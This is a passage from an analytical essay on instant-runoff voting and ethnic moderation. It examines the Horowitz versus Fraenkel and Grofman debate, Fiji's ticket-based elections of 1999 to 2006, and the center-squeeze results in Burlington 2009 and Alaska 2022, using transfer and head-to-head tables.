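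He also said, incorrectly, that the model rules out such early transfers. The model includes both kinds of ranking, and eight of mI's 18 supporters in Case 3 start with mild rankings. Fraenkel and Grofman accused him of changing his theory. In 1991 he had written that if voters were reluctant to cross ethnic lines, the law could require them to give second or third preferences. But compulsory ranking doesn't help in Case 2, where mF's supporters already give their second preferences to rF. It helps when the minority is the smallest bloc, because it prevents minority voters from ending their rankings before they choose between the majority's two parties.

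In the model's Case 2, the second preferences of the majority group's moderates matter most, because their party drops out while a radical from their own group is still in the count. Evidence that minority voters would accept a moderate from the majority doesn't show how those moderates would rank the remaining parties.

Fraenkel and Grofman's main evidence comes from Northern Ireland, which uses the single transferable vote, a multi-seat relative of IRV. In the first two Assembly elections after the 1998 peace agreement, most transfers stayed within the unionist or nationalist bloc. They also cite the political scientist Brendan O'Leary as evidence of severe rankings among the relevant voters. He told them that supporters of the moderate unionist party were much more likely to rank the hard-line unionists next than the moderate nationalists.

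Horowitz had already offered another explanation for similar behavior in Northern Ireland's 1973 election. In a three-seat constituency, a candidate needs just over a quarter of the vote to win, so parties could win seats without the other community's votes and had little reason to bargain for its second preferences. If voters follow their leaders, severe rankings may partly result from that low threshold, and IRV's majority threshold might produce milder ones. The Northern Irish evidence therefore counts against expecting mild rankings from the start, but it doesn't show how voters would respond to party deals under IRV.

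### Likely or certain?

Horowitz also protested that he had never claimed IRV always favors moderates, only that it is likely to. Fraenkel and Grofman called this a retreat in *The failure of the alternative vote as a tool for ethnic moderation* (2006), and a year later they listed passages he had written without qualification, such as "The alternative vote … favors moderates" from 2003. The charge is only partly fair, because Horowitz had already said in his 1997 chapter on Fiji that some of IRV's incentives point away from moderation and that it doesn't draw every party toward the center.

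Cases 2 and 3 show what IRV can do, and Fraenkel and Grofman say that they were meant to show only this. Such counterexamples can't refute a claim about what is likely, but Horowitz needs evidence about frequency to support one. In 2006 he accepted that there are "no good predictors of the incidence of moderate outcomes", and still advised divided societies to "follow the odds" and adopt IRV. The odds depend on how often the majority's moderates are the smallest bloc and how many of their supporters have mild rankings, and neither side's examples provide those figures.

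Evidence from other countries is hard to apply to this model. *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States* (Horowitz, 2008) points to Papua New Guinea, where candidates under IRV needed votes from several groups. After the country changed to plurality, they could win with the votes of their own kin, and violence between groups increased. Fraenkel and Grofman attribute the violence to the end of colonial policing and the fragmented vote to the large number of clans. Under either explanation, a contest among many clans has no obvious axis with two moderates in the middle. Horowitz also cites research on India, where anti-Muslim violence is rarer and less severe in states whose ruling party depends partly on Muslim votes. This supports vote pooling, but India elects its legislators by plurality, so it isn't evidence that IRV increases vote pooling.

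Coakley and Fraenkel (2017), in *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting*, later examined transfers and seat shares in the seven deeply divided polities that had used preferential voting for legislative or presidential elections. They found little support for the claim that it steers politics toward moderates. Fraenkel took part in the original dispute, and seven cases are few, but the study does address how often preferential voting has this effect, and its findings are unfavorable to Horowitz.

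## Fiji in 1999 and 2001: votes that skipped along the axis

The main moderate parties of Fiji's two largest ethnic groups negotiated the 1997 constitution, which introduced IRV, and ran as allies in the first election under it, in May 1999. They lost to the Fiji Labour Party, which had almost no ethnic Fijian supporters but won its majority with votes transferred from ethnic Fijian parties. One of those parties thought the constitution betrayed indigenous Fijians. If voters and parties were arranged on a single ethnic axis, its votes should have gone to almost any other party before Labour. In *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, Fraenkel and Grofman (2006) compared the parties' official rankings with that axis for 1999 and for the next election, in 2001.

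### Ballots that the parties filled in

Fiji's parliament had 71 seats. In 46 of them, called communal seats, only members of one ethnic group could vote. The other 25 were open to everyone, and each voter had one vote for a communal seat and one for an open seat. Hopes for cross-ethnic politics rested on the open seats. All of these had mixed electorates, though in two the minority was below 15%.

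Voting was compulsory, and a ballot counted only if it ranked at least 75% of the candidates. Voters could number the candidates themselves or tick one party, an option borrowed from the Australian Senate. A tick adopted the party's ticket, a complete ranking that the party had lodged with the elections office. In 1999, 92% of voters ticked a party. Coakley and Fraenkel (2014), in *Resolving conflict in bipolar societies*, put the usual figure at 92 to 95%.

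In most IRV elections a party can only recommend a ranking, but in Fiji party officials decided nearly all the transfers. The commission that designed the system wanted these party rankings, called tickets, so that parties could keep their deals with each other. According to Wadan Narsey, a spokesman for one of the moderate parties, politicians also doubted that their supporters would rank parties across ethnic lines on their own. Even though voters could simply accept a party's ticket, 8.7% of ballots were invalid in 1999 and 12.1% in 2001.

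### Placing the parties

To use their four-party model, Fraenkel and Grofman had to label each real party as moderate or radical, which they did mainly by its attitude to the 1997 constitution. They classed the governing SVT, led by Sitiveni Rabuka, and the Indo-Fijian National Federation Party (NFP) as moderate because these parties had made the constitutional compromise. (Rabuka had led a coup in 1987, so the label describes his later politics.) They also classed two smaller Fijian parties, the Fijian Association Party (FAP) and the Party of National Unity (PANU), as moderate. They classed two parties that opposed the constitution, the VLV and the NVTLP, as radical.

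Labour, which they classed as the radical Indo-Fijian party, is the hardest to place. Its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, had signed the final constitutional proposal but also pressed for more reserved Indo-Fijian seats, and his party called the agreement between the SVT and the NFP a sell-out. In the campaign, Labour talked mostly about living standards: "The constitution won't put food in your mouth."

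Fraenkel and Grofman therefore added a left-right axis to their map. It helps explain why the FAP, the Fijian party closest to Labour on economic questions, joined Labour's alliance. It is less helpful in explaining why PANU joined, since PANU had first courted the SVT. The three allies agreed to exchange preferences but made no agreement about leases on native land or whether the prime minister should be an ethnic Fijian. They were united by a wish to remove the government, and Fraenkel and Grofman describe them as an alliance of "outs" against "ins".

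### Which tickets fitted the axis

A ticket could rank many parties, so Fraenkel and Grofman reduced each ticket to four entries, the highest-ranked party of each type. They left out tickets that were missing any of the four types. The table gives the number of single-peaked tickets out of all the complete ones for the open seats.

| Party | Type | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVT | Moderate Fijian | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
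| NFP | Moderate Indo-Fijian | 13 of 13 | 16 of 16 |
| FAP | Moderate Fijian | 0 of 14 | 16 of 16 |
| PANU | Moderate Fijian | 0 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Labour | Radical Indo-Fijian | 0 of 13 | 5 of 17 |
| VLV | Radical Fijian | 4 of 13 | – |
| NVTLP | Radical Fijian | 2 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| SDL | Radical Fijian | – | 10 of 17 |
| CAMV | Radical Fijian | – | 6 of 17 |
| BKV | Radical Fijian | – | 5 of 7 |
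| NLUP | Moderate Fijian | – | 17 of 17 |

Overall, 33 of 81 tickets (41%) fitted the axis in 1999 and 98 of 139 (71%) in 2001.

When a moderate Fijian party ranks itself first, its ticket is single-peaked if it ranks the NFP above Labour and off-axis otherwise. The FAP and PANU tickets were off-axis in 1999 because they ranked Labour, the radical Indo-Fijian party, above the NFP, the moderate one.

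This also means the result does not depend on how Fraenkel and Grofman labeled the two Indo-Fijian parties. If Labour were the moderate party and the NFP the radical one, the FAP's tickets would fit the axis and the SVT's would not. The two alliances ranked the Indo-Fijian parties in opposite orders, so one alliance's tickets do not fit whichever party is labeled moderate.

The test is harder for radical parties to pass because only one of the six rankings that begin with a given radical party is single-peaked, compared with three of six for a moderate party. The SDL's 10 of 17 is therefore a closer fit than it looks. In 2001 the radical Fijian parties were somewhat indifferent about which moderate party they ranked higher, but they consistently put Labour last.

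The FAP's record is the clearest evidence in the table. Fraenkel and Grofman classed it as moderate Fijian at both elections, but it went from 0 of 14 to 16 of 16. Between the elections, it left Labour's alliance and joined the SVT and NFP in the Moderates Forum. Its tickets followed its alliances, so an analyst who knew only its place on the ethnic axis could not have predicted both sets.

A different axis, with the government parties at one end and Labour's alliance at the other, might fit the 1999 tickets better, but it would have been a poor guide to 2001, when the FAP had changed sides.

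### The Nadroga count

In the open constituency of Nadroga, a single transfer decided the 1999 result.

| Party | First count | After the NFP dropped out | After the FAP dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVT | 6,377 | 6,396 | 6,411 |
| Labour | 6,239 | 6,255 | 7,906 |
| FAP | 1,667 | 1,667 | – |
| NFP | 35 | – | – |

When the FAP dropped out, the SVT led Labour by 141 votes. The FAP and the SVT were both moderate Fijian parties, so based on the ethnic axis, the FAP's votes should have gone to the SVT. If all 1,667 had done so, the SVT would have won by 8,063 to 6,255.

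The SVT didn't need nearly that many. Labour, as the trailing finalist, had a critical transfer share of ½ + 141/(2 × 1,667), or about 54%, so the SVT needed only about 46%, or 764 of the 1,667 votes. A forecaster could have misjudged 900 of the FAP's voters and still have picked the right winner. In fact, 1,651 votes went to Labour and 15, less than 1%, went to the SVT (the published totals leave one vote unaccounted for).

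The order of the parties alone doesn't rule out this transfer. If the FAP stood between Labour and the SVT, its supporters could rank either one second and still have single-peaked ballots. But if the two moderate Fijian parties were closer to each other than to Labour, most FAP supporters would rank the SVT second under the nearest-party rule. It is very hard to find a reasonable spacing of the three parties that would produce a 99% transfer to Labour.

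Both finalists were also ethnic Fijians. *Indigenous title disputes*, a chapter on the role of chiefs in Fijian elections, identifies the SVT's Ratu Sakiusa Makutu as the paramount chief of Nadroga and Labour's Ratu Mosese Volavola as a chief of lower rank. An FAP supporter could therefore help Labour without choosing an Indo-Fijian representative. A model that places candidates only by party misses this. The four-type ticket test misses it too, and because the test cannot detect a choice between two moderate Fijian parties, an FAP ticket could have put the SVT last and still passed.

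### Eighteen leads and eight seats

Across the country, the SVT led the first count in 18 constituencies but won only eight seats, so it lost at least ten of those leads through transfers. The NFP won no seats. Labour won 37 of the 71 seats: all 19 Indo-Fijian communal seats and 18 of the 25 open ones. It won only five of those open seats with a majority of first preferences. Transfers from the FAP and PANU provided its margin of victory in eight others, and transfers from the VLV did so in the remaining five.

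The VLV's transfers to Labour were the strangest part of the election, because the VLV was a radical Fijian party that had no alliance with Labour. In Lami, where only a fifth of the electorate was Indo-Fijian, VLV votes reached Labour as seventh preferences on the ninth count. In Tailevu South–Lomaiviti, they reached Labour as fifth preferences on the sixth count. The VLV had ranked Labour near the bottom in both seats, but the SVT even lower. Without these two seats, Labour would have had 35, one short of a majority.

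Fraenkel and Grofman cited these transfers to argue to Horowitz that one party can help another without forming a coalition. They expect this to happen much less often where voters can stop ranking when they choose. A VLV voter who disliked both finalists could then have left them unranked, and the ballot would have counted for neither.

Fraenkel and Grofman also added up the transfers among the main parties in the open seats.

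| Share of all transfers | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Between moderates of different groups | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| From moderates to the other group's radicals | 44.7% | 17.4% |
| From radicals to the other group's moderates | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Between radicals of different groups | 21.0% | 6.6% |
| All transfers between groups | 70.5% | 46.7% |

Many votes crossed ethnic lines in 1999, but very few went to moderates. This conclusion, unlike the ticket test, depends on classifying Labour as radical. If Labour counts as moderate, the 44.7% is mostly the kind of exchange Horowitz had hoped for.

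Horowitz at first treated the election as a success. Chaudhry became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister and appointed a cabinet of mostly ethnic Fijians. Horowitz wrote that the electoral incentives had been weak but had a "powerful effect".

The government's record is better evidence of what the exchange had achieved. In Horowitz's theory, parties must compromise on policy to win transfers, but Labour's allies had transferred their votes without agreeing on who should lead the country. They rebelled within days of the result, when Chaudhry said he would be prime minister. A year later, ethnic Fijian extremists led by George Speight overthrew him.

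Scoop's *The Failure of Electoral Engineering in Fiji*, published soon after the coup, argued that the election had made a coup more likely by nearly wiping out the parliamentary opposition. The SVT won 38% of the ethnic Fijian vote, the largest share of any party, but only about a ninth of the seats. The opposition's losses may have contributed to the coup, but IRV can't be the whole explanation, because the army had also overthrown a government backed mainly by Indo-Fijians in 1987, a month after an election held under plurality.

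### 2001: a better fit and a worse result for moderates

After a court restored the constitution, Fiji voted again in August 2001. The coup had polarized the electorate. The SDL, a new party founded by the interim prime minister, Laisenia Qarase, opposed the 1997 constitution and won half the vote in the ethnic Fijian communal seats. Speight's party, the CAMV, won another 20%. In the Indo-Fijian communal seats, Labour's share rose from 66% to 75%. The parties that Fraenkel and Grofman class as moderate fell from 48.7% to 21.3% of first preferences and from 23 seats to 3.

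The Moderates Forum parties' tickets fitted the axis almost perfectly, but often helped the SDL because they ranked it second-to-last and Labour last. Such a ticket is a mild ranking for the NFP, but even mild rankings guarantee a moderate winner only if the moderates have more than a third of first preferences, and nationally they had about a fifth. Once the moderates were eliminated, their tickets could only decide which radical party won.

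The SDL won 12 open seats on transfers, and in eight of them the Moderates Forum supplied the margin. In its three closest wins the SDL relied on transfers from the NFP, so Indo-Fijian moderates helped elect Fijian radicals. These transfers are consistent with a single-peaked ranking, because the NFP stood between Labour and the SDL and could rank either one next after the Fijian moderates. The nearest-party rule would have predicted that the NFP's transfers would go to Labour, which was next to it on the axis.

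The moderates did badly in both elections, but for different reasons. In 1999 they had nearly half the first preferences, but tickets that did not follow the axis transferred votes past the SVT and NFP. In 2001 the tickets mostly followed the axis, but the moderates had too few votes to stay in the count. Fraenkel and Grofman found only two open seats across both elections where transfers from one ethnic group elected a moderate from the other. Both were in 2001, and a court-ordered recount reversed one of the results.

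### 2006: two parties and few decisive transfers

By the May 2006 election, transfers had little effect on the outcome. Labour and the SDL won nearly every seat, with Labour taking 12 of the open seats and the SDL 13. Coakley and Fraenkel report that every candidate who led the first count won. Plurality would therefore have elected the same parliament from the same first preferences.

In *Bipolar realignment under the alternative vote system*, Fraenkel describes how the parties' strategies had changed. The cross-ethnic alliance of 1999 and the Moderates Forum of 2001 had both disappeared. The smaller moderate parties expected a contest between the two large ethnic parties, so they sought a deal with one of them before the election. This undermined an assumption behind the reform that IRV would sustain several parties in each ethnic group and make them compete for each other's transfers.

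The 2006 election is a poor test of the axis. When two candidates take almost all the vote, the ranking of the others seldom matters, so a one-dimensional model can predict the winners correctly even if it is wrong about most of the ballots. Another coup followed later that year, and the constitution was abolished in 2009.

### What tickets reveal about voters

Tickets record what party officials decided before the election. When an FAP supporter ticked the FAP's box and the vote ended up with Labour, the supporter did not necessarily prefer Labour to the SVT. The voter may have agreed with the ticket, accepted it out of loyalty, or never looked at it.

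The obvious check is how voters who numbered their own ballots ranked the parties. Fiji's officials recorded transfers from these ballots separately, but the elections office misplaced most of the 1999 forms and lost the 2001 forms for the crucial Central Division. Fraenkel and Grofman considered the second loss suspicious and raised the missing forms with the electoral commission.

If the FAP's voters in Nadroga numbered their own ballots at the national rate of 8%, about 130 of them did so. Only 15 FAP votes went to the SVT, so most of those 130 must have preferred Labour as well. But the local rate could have been much lower, and some voters may have chosen Volavola over Makutu for reasons unrelated to their parties.

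Narsey's account suggests the opposite. If politicians were right that supporters would otherwise have stayed within their own group, voters' own rankings would have fitted the ethnic axis better than the tickets did, and Labour would have lost some of the seats it won with Fijian transfers. Coakley and Fraenkel's comparison with Northern Ireland gives this some support, because voters there rank the candidates themselves and very few transfers cross the communal divide. Some evidence also suggests that transfers there helped the more moderate party within each bloc, whereas in Fiji they tended to help the more radical parties. However, the two places differ in many other ways, so the tickets are not the only possible cause.

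The distinction between parties' and voters' preferences matters a great deal for explaining an IRV result, but not for predicting the winner, because officials transfer votes as the ballots direct. The 1999 tickets are strong evidence that party strategy can produce off-axis ballots, but weak evidence that ordinary Fijians thought about politics in more than one dimension.

### Who or what was to blame

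According to *Preferential voting and Indo-Fijian minority strategy* (Ramesh 2007), the political scientist Benjamin Reilly attributes Fiji's problems to party elites' control of the tickets, not to IRV itself. This is a reasonable defense of the counting rule, at least for 1999. It helps Horowitz less, because his theory relies on party leaders making deals and delivering their supporters' votes. Tickets let leaders do this almost perfectly, and they used that power to bring down the government without agreeing on ethnic policy. Abolishing tickets also might not have saved the moderates in 2001, when their main problem was a lack of first preferences.

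Even before the 1999 election, Horowitz complained that Fiji had too few open seats and that they weren't ethnically mixed enough. The review commission had proposed 45 open seats and 25 reserved ones, and politicians roughly reversed the numbers. Fraenkel and Grofman accept that national strategies could have made it harder for candidates in open seats to bargain across ethnic lines, but see little sign that this happened. About 70% of the transfers in those seats crossed the ethnic divide in 1999 and 47% in 2001. The existing open seats gave moderates little help, though having more of them might have made parties keener to moderate.

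By 2006 Horowitz acknowledged that the system had not achieved its aims in 2001. According to Fraenkel and Grofman's rejoinder that year, he attributed the mismatch between votes and seats largely to malapportionment (some constituencies had many more voters than others). They reject this explanation, and the SVT's result in 1999 supports them. Malapportionment can leave a party leading in fewer constituencies than its national vote would suggest, but only transfers can make it lose a constituency where it leads, and the SVT lost at least ten of these.

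Fraenkel and Grofman argue that proportional representation would have served the moderates better. The moderates won 32% of the seats with 49% of first preferences in 1999, and 4% with 21% in 2001. Strict proportionality would have given them about 35 seats in 1999 and 15 in 2001. Arms (2006), in *Failure of AV and case for PR, Fiji*, also concludes that a proportional system would have done more for national unity and multiethnic government. These seat figures are rough, since parties and voters would have behaved differently under another system. The 1999 figures also count the FAP and PANU as moderates, although both had helped defeat the other moderates.

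In their 2017 study, Coakley and Fraenkel compare Fiji with six other divided polities: Northern Ireland, Papua New Guinea, Estonia, Sri Lanka, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Southern Rhodesia. Their findings are generally negative, but they say preferential voting might give moderates more than their proportional share of seats where constituencies have few seats, ranking is compulsory and ticket voting is widespread. Fiji met all three conditions. They warn, however, that such heavily engineered systems may instead favor the larger parties or produce erratic results.

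## Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022: when the middle candidate is eliminated

In Fiji, party officials wrote most of the rankings, and the elections office lost many of the records. American voters rank the candidates themselves, and many election offices publish a cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every ballot. Such files exist for the two best-known American examples of a center squeeze. In 2009, Burlington, Vermont, elected a Progressive mayor although more voters preferred the Democrat to him. In August 2022, Alaska elected a Democrat to Congress although more voters preferred one of her Republican opponents to her.

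### The two counts

The Burlington election had five candidates. Dan Smith, an independent, and James Simpson, a Green, were eliminated first. That left the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. At this stage Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554, according to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021). Montroll was eliminated next. Of his ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss, 767 went to Wright and 455 were exhausted. Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064.

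Alaska's first IRV election was a special election to replace Congressman Don Young, who had died. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, reports the official first preferences as 75,799 for the Democrat Mary Peltola, 58,973 for the Republican Sarah Palin and 53,810 for the Republican Nick Begich. After Begich was eliminated, 27,053 of his ballots went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola and 11,290 were exhausted. Peltola won by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

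The obvious axis runs from Kiss through Montroll to Wright in Burlington, and from Peltola through Begich to Palin in Alaska. The table sorts all the ballots by how they rank the candidates along this axis.

| Ballot | Burlington | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Left first, middle second | 2,043 | 47,407 |
| Left first, right second (off-axis) | 371 | 4,645 |
| Left only | 568 | 23,747 |
| Middle first, left second | 1,332 | 15,467 |
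| Middle first, right second | 767 | 27,053 |
| Middle only | 455 | 11,290 |
| Right first, middle second | 1,513 | 34,049 |
| Right first, left second (off-axis) | 495 | 3,652 |
| Right only | 1,289 | 21,272 |
| Total | 8,833 | 188,582 |

These rows are enough to work out every two-way contest. A ballot that ranks only one of the two candidates counts for that candidate, and a ballot that ranks neither counts for neither.

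| Contest | Burlington | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Middle against left | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | Begich 87,859, Peltola 79,451 |
| Middle against right | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | Begich 101,217, Palin 63,618 |
| Left against right | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Peltola 91,266, Palin 86,026 |

Montroll and Begich each win both of their contests, so each was the Condorcet winner. (Montroll would also have beaten Smith and Simpson.)

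### Which ballots test the axis

The transfer figures that officials publish for the last round don't show whether voters fit on a single axis. All of those transfers came from the middle candidate's supporters, and even on a single axis, those supporters could go either way.

Transfers decided both elections. In each, about 64% of the eliminated candidate's ballots that ranked a finalist went to the finalist who was trailing. The share needed to win (the critical transfer share) was 57.5% for Kiss, who won in Burlington, and 69.8% for Palin, who lost in Alaska. An analyst who knew the correct axis would still have needed a poll to predict these different outcomes.

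Voters whose first choice is an outer candidate fit a single axis only if their second choice is the middle candidate. The count never reached these second choices, so, as Clelland points out, the official results alone could not have identified Begich as the Condorcet winner.

In Burlington, 866 ballots (about 10%) were off-axis, compared with 8,297 (4%) in Alaska. These percentages overstate how well the axis fits, because they include supporters of the middle candidate and voters who ranked only one candidate, whose ballots cannot be off-axis. Among the outer candidates' voters who ranked a second choice, 20% were off-axis in Burlington and 9% in Alaska. If they had picked their second choices at random, the figure would have been 50%.

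Wright's supporters fit the one-dimensional model worst, with a quarter of them ranking the Progressive above the Democrat. The share who passed over the middle candidate was 15% among Kiss's supporters, 10% among Palin's and 9% among Peltola's.

No other ordering of the candidates produces fewer off-axis ballots. With three candidates, the off-axis ballots are those that put the middle candidate last. In Burlington, there would be 2,280 such ballots with Kiss in the middle and 3,375 with Wright there. In Alaska, either alternative ordering would produce more than 61,000.

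The 2021 race for Minneapolis's Ward 2 council seat fits a single axis less well than the Burlington and Alaska elections. McCune and McCune found that, head to head, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab, so there was no Condorcet winner. Each of the three came last on at least 1,700 of the 6,029 ballots that ranked a second choice. Even the best axis doesn't fit 28% of those ballots, compared with 13% in Burlington and 6% in Alaska.

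### How secure was the middle candidate's claim?

The axis gives the right Condorcet winner in both elections but greatly overstates the winner's lead. If all of Palin's supporters had ranked Begich second, he would have beaten Peltola by 36,984 votes. His actual lead was 8,408. Each of the 21,272 Palin supporters who ranked nobody else reduced the lead by one vote, and each of the 3,652 who ranked Peltola second reduced it by two. In Burlington, the same calculation reduces Montroll's lead over Kiss from 2,869 to 590. Truncated ballots reduced the lead more than off-axis ballots did in both places, and about three times as much in Alaska.

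A fairly small further change in second choices would have removed the middle candidate's head-to-head lead. In Burlington, Kiss would have tied Montroll if 295 of the 1,513 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second, about one in five, had ranked Kiss second instead. One more would have put Kiss ahead. In Alaska, Peltola would have led Begich if 4,205 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second, about one in eight, had ranked Peltola second instead.

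Kiss and Peltola each already beat the other finalist, so these changes would make them the Condorcet winners. The official count would not change, as in the earlier example with Left, Center and Right.

The same result would have required twice as many voters, 591 in Burlington and 8,409 in Alaska, if they had left second place blank instead of switching.

If 465 of the 2,043 voters who ranked Kiss first and Montroll second had ranked Wright second instead, Wright would have beaten Montroll head-to-head. Montroll would still have beaten Kiss and Kiss would still have beaten Wright, so there would have been no Condorcet winner. In Alaska, the equivalent change would require 18,800 of Peltola's voters, which is much harder to imagine.

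The middle candidates' head-to-head wins are sensitive to changes in the second choices that voters recorded, but quite robust to the ones they left out. If the 1,289 Burlington voters who ranked only Wright had been made to choose between Montroll and Kiss, Kiss would have needed 940 of them, or 73%, to overtake Montroll. Only 25% of the Wright supporters who did choose preferred Kiss. In Alaska, Peltola would have needed 70% of the voters who ranked only Palin to overtake Begich, compared with the 10% she received among Palin supporters who did choose. People who rank one candidate may well differ from people who rank three, but they would have to differ enormously to reverse either result.

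### Was Begich in the center?

"Center" can mean that a candidate's views lie between the other candidates' views, or that few people object to the candidate. The ballots are direct evidence only of how people feel about the candidate, not of where the candidate's views lie.

Party alone doesn't explain the Alaskan rankings. Among Peltola's supporters, 69% ranked one of the two Republicans, Begich or Palin, second, and 91% of those chose Begich. Voters who cared only about party would have had no reason to prefer one Republican to the other. Begich's supporters were not especially loyal to their candidate's party, since 36% of those with a second choice preferred Peltola, the Democrat.

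An ideological explanation is that Palin stood further right, as *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) places her. In *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) also emphasize her personality and history. Palin had been the Republican candidate for vice president and was unusually polarizing. In their reading, most Alaskans wanted a Republican and most did not want Palin. Begich, by contrast, had the advantage of belonging to what *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes as a powerful Alaskan political family.

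The rankings can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who finds Palin too conservative and someone who finds her unfit for office may both rank Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third. The small number of off-axis ballots doesn't help either, because in a three-way race, disliking an outer candidate, for whatever reason, never makes a ballot off-axis. Personality could therefore have mattered a great deal in Alaska without affecting the test result.

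It can't have been the only factor, though. Voters as a whole preferred Peltola to Palin, but Begich's supporters who had a second choice preferred Palin by 64% to 36%, presumably because of party or ideology.

The same three Alaska candidates ran again in November 2022, this time for the full term, along with Chris Bye, who got less than 2%. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, found that Palin again finished ahead of Begich, by about 5,000 votes, but that Peltola was now the Condorcet winner. They think higher turnout was the most likely reason for Peltola's gains. She was also the incumbent by then.

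The candidates probably did not change places on the left-right axis in three months. More importantly, the November count again went to a final round, so Peltola did not have a majority of first preferences. If every ballot had been complete and had fitted an axis with Peltola at one end and Begich next to her, everyone else's supporters would have preferred Begich to her, and he would have won their two-way contest. Peltola must have won it because some ballots were truncated or did not fit the axis, so using the axis alone would have given the wrong Condorcet winner.

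For Burlington, the party labels give a plausible left-to-right order, but there is less evidence about why some voters departed from it. Kiss was the incumbent, so the 495 voters who ranked Wright first and Kiss second were not simply voting against the man in office, as Labour's allies in Fiji had done. They may have liked his record, disliked Montroll, or cared about some city issue on which the Republican and the Progressive were closer, but the ballots don't show their reasons. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* draws a similar conclusion from a larger set of elections, which don't match its spatial models precisely even when the result is best understood as a center squeeze.

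### The case that IRV failed

The simplest complaint is that most voters with a preference between the winner and the eliminated middle candidate preferred the middle candidate. In Burlington that candidate was Montroll, who also wins under all five versions of the points-based Borda count tested in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025).

Supporters of IRV tell voters that they can safely rank their favorite first, because their second choice will count if the favorite loses. A second complaint, made by Bristow-Johnson (2023) in *The Performance of Ranked Choice Voting in Burlington, Vermont*, is that this wasn't true for Wright's supporters. Wright lost only in the final round, after Montroll had been eliminated, so the 1,513 Wright supporters who had ranked Montroll second got their last choice, as did 34,049 Palin supporters in Alaska.

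Wright and Palin were spoilers, meaning losing candidates whose presence changed the winner. Without Wright, Montroll would have beaten Kiss, and without Palin, Begich would have beaten Peltola. Begich would also have won if 2,582 of the Palin supporters who ranked him second had ranked him first, because Palin would then have been eliminated instead of him. In Burlington, 372 of Wright's supporters could have elected Montroll in the same way.

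Peltola could have lost by gaining votes. Graham-Squire and McCune imagine 6,000 people who voted only for Palin switching to Peltola. Palin then falls to 52,973 votes, behind Begich, and is eliminated, and Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. The same thing happens if anywhere from 5,164 to 8,407 of these voters switch. If fewer switch, Begich is still eliminated first, and if more than 8,408 do, Peltola beats him. Burlington has the same problem, which theorists call a monotonicity paradox.

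IRV's defenders point out that plurality would not have elected the Condorcet winner in either election. In Alaska it would have elected Peltola, as IRV did. In Burlington it would have elected Wright, who lost to both Kiss and Montroll head to head, while IRV elected Kiss.

In a three-way race, IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first preferences. Electing Begich would therefore have meant electing the candidate who came third in first preferences, and Graham-Squire and McCune expect that Peltola's supporters would have protested.

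Neither Begich nor Montroll had a majority of all ballots against the candidate who won. Begich had 46.6% against Peltola, and Montroll had 46.0% against Kiss. Critics often note that Peltola's final total was also below a majority, at 48.4% of all ballots, because some ballots were exhausted. It is therefore an overstatement to call either Begich or Montroll "the majority's choice", though this doesn't refute the Condorcet argument, which compares voters who expressed a preference.

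The tactical complaint looks weaker after the November election. The August result served as a nearly perfect poll for Palin's supporters, yet most of them still ranked her first. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as evidence that voters rarely exploit opportunities to vote tactically. It could equally be evidence that voters don't protect themselves from a center squeeze even when they can foresee it.

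### How often it happens

Most defenders of IRV argue that such results are rare, and the data support this. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 American political elections from 2004 to 2022 in which no candidate had a majority of first preferences. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and IRV failed to elect that candidate twice, in Burlington and Alaska, a failure rate of 1.1%.

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) use a larger collection of 538 American elections through 2024, including 28 held by the American Psychological Association. All but two had a Condorcet winner; the exceptions were the Minneapolis race and a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California. Todd and Volić examine two elections in which IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner, Burlington and Alaska. If those were the only ones, the failure rate would be about 0.4%.

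Burlington 2009 and Alaska 2022 probably weren't the only IRV elections in which the loser would have beaten every other candidate head-to-head. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* identifies two more, a 2021 council election in Moab, Utah, which filled more than one seat, and the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia. Its search was for elections in which IRV chose an especially weak candidate, so it could have missed similar cases with a stronger winner.

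The largest comparison so far is the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 2,000 political elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland. It concludes that IRV and methods that always elect a Condorcet winner choose the same winner so often that the choice between them makes little practical difference. More than half of those elections come from Scotland, where most contests fill several seats, so they are weaker evidence of how IRV works when voters use it.

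The measured rate at which IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner also depends on which elections are counted. FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, reports in *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet Winners* that the Condorcet winner won all 138 elections it counted. But in 92 of them the winner had a majority of first preferences, which guarantees being the Condorcet winner. IRV could have failed only in the other 46, and many of those were not close.

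Even the 1.1% figure, which leaves out first-round majorities, includes many races with no serious third candidate. The rate among races with three strong candidates must be higher, but none of these tallies counts those races separately. Two misses are also too few for a precise estimate. If the elections were independent draws, two in 181 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 4%.

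The counts also leave out middle candidates who didn't run because they expected to be squeezed. If IRV discourages such candidates, as the simulations with mobile candidates suggest it might, the rate of observed failures would be low partly because those candidates stayed out.

Burlington's voters didn't wait for a larger sample. They repealed IRV in 2010, by 52% to 48%.

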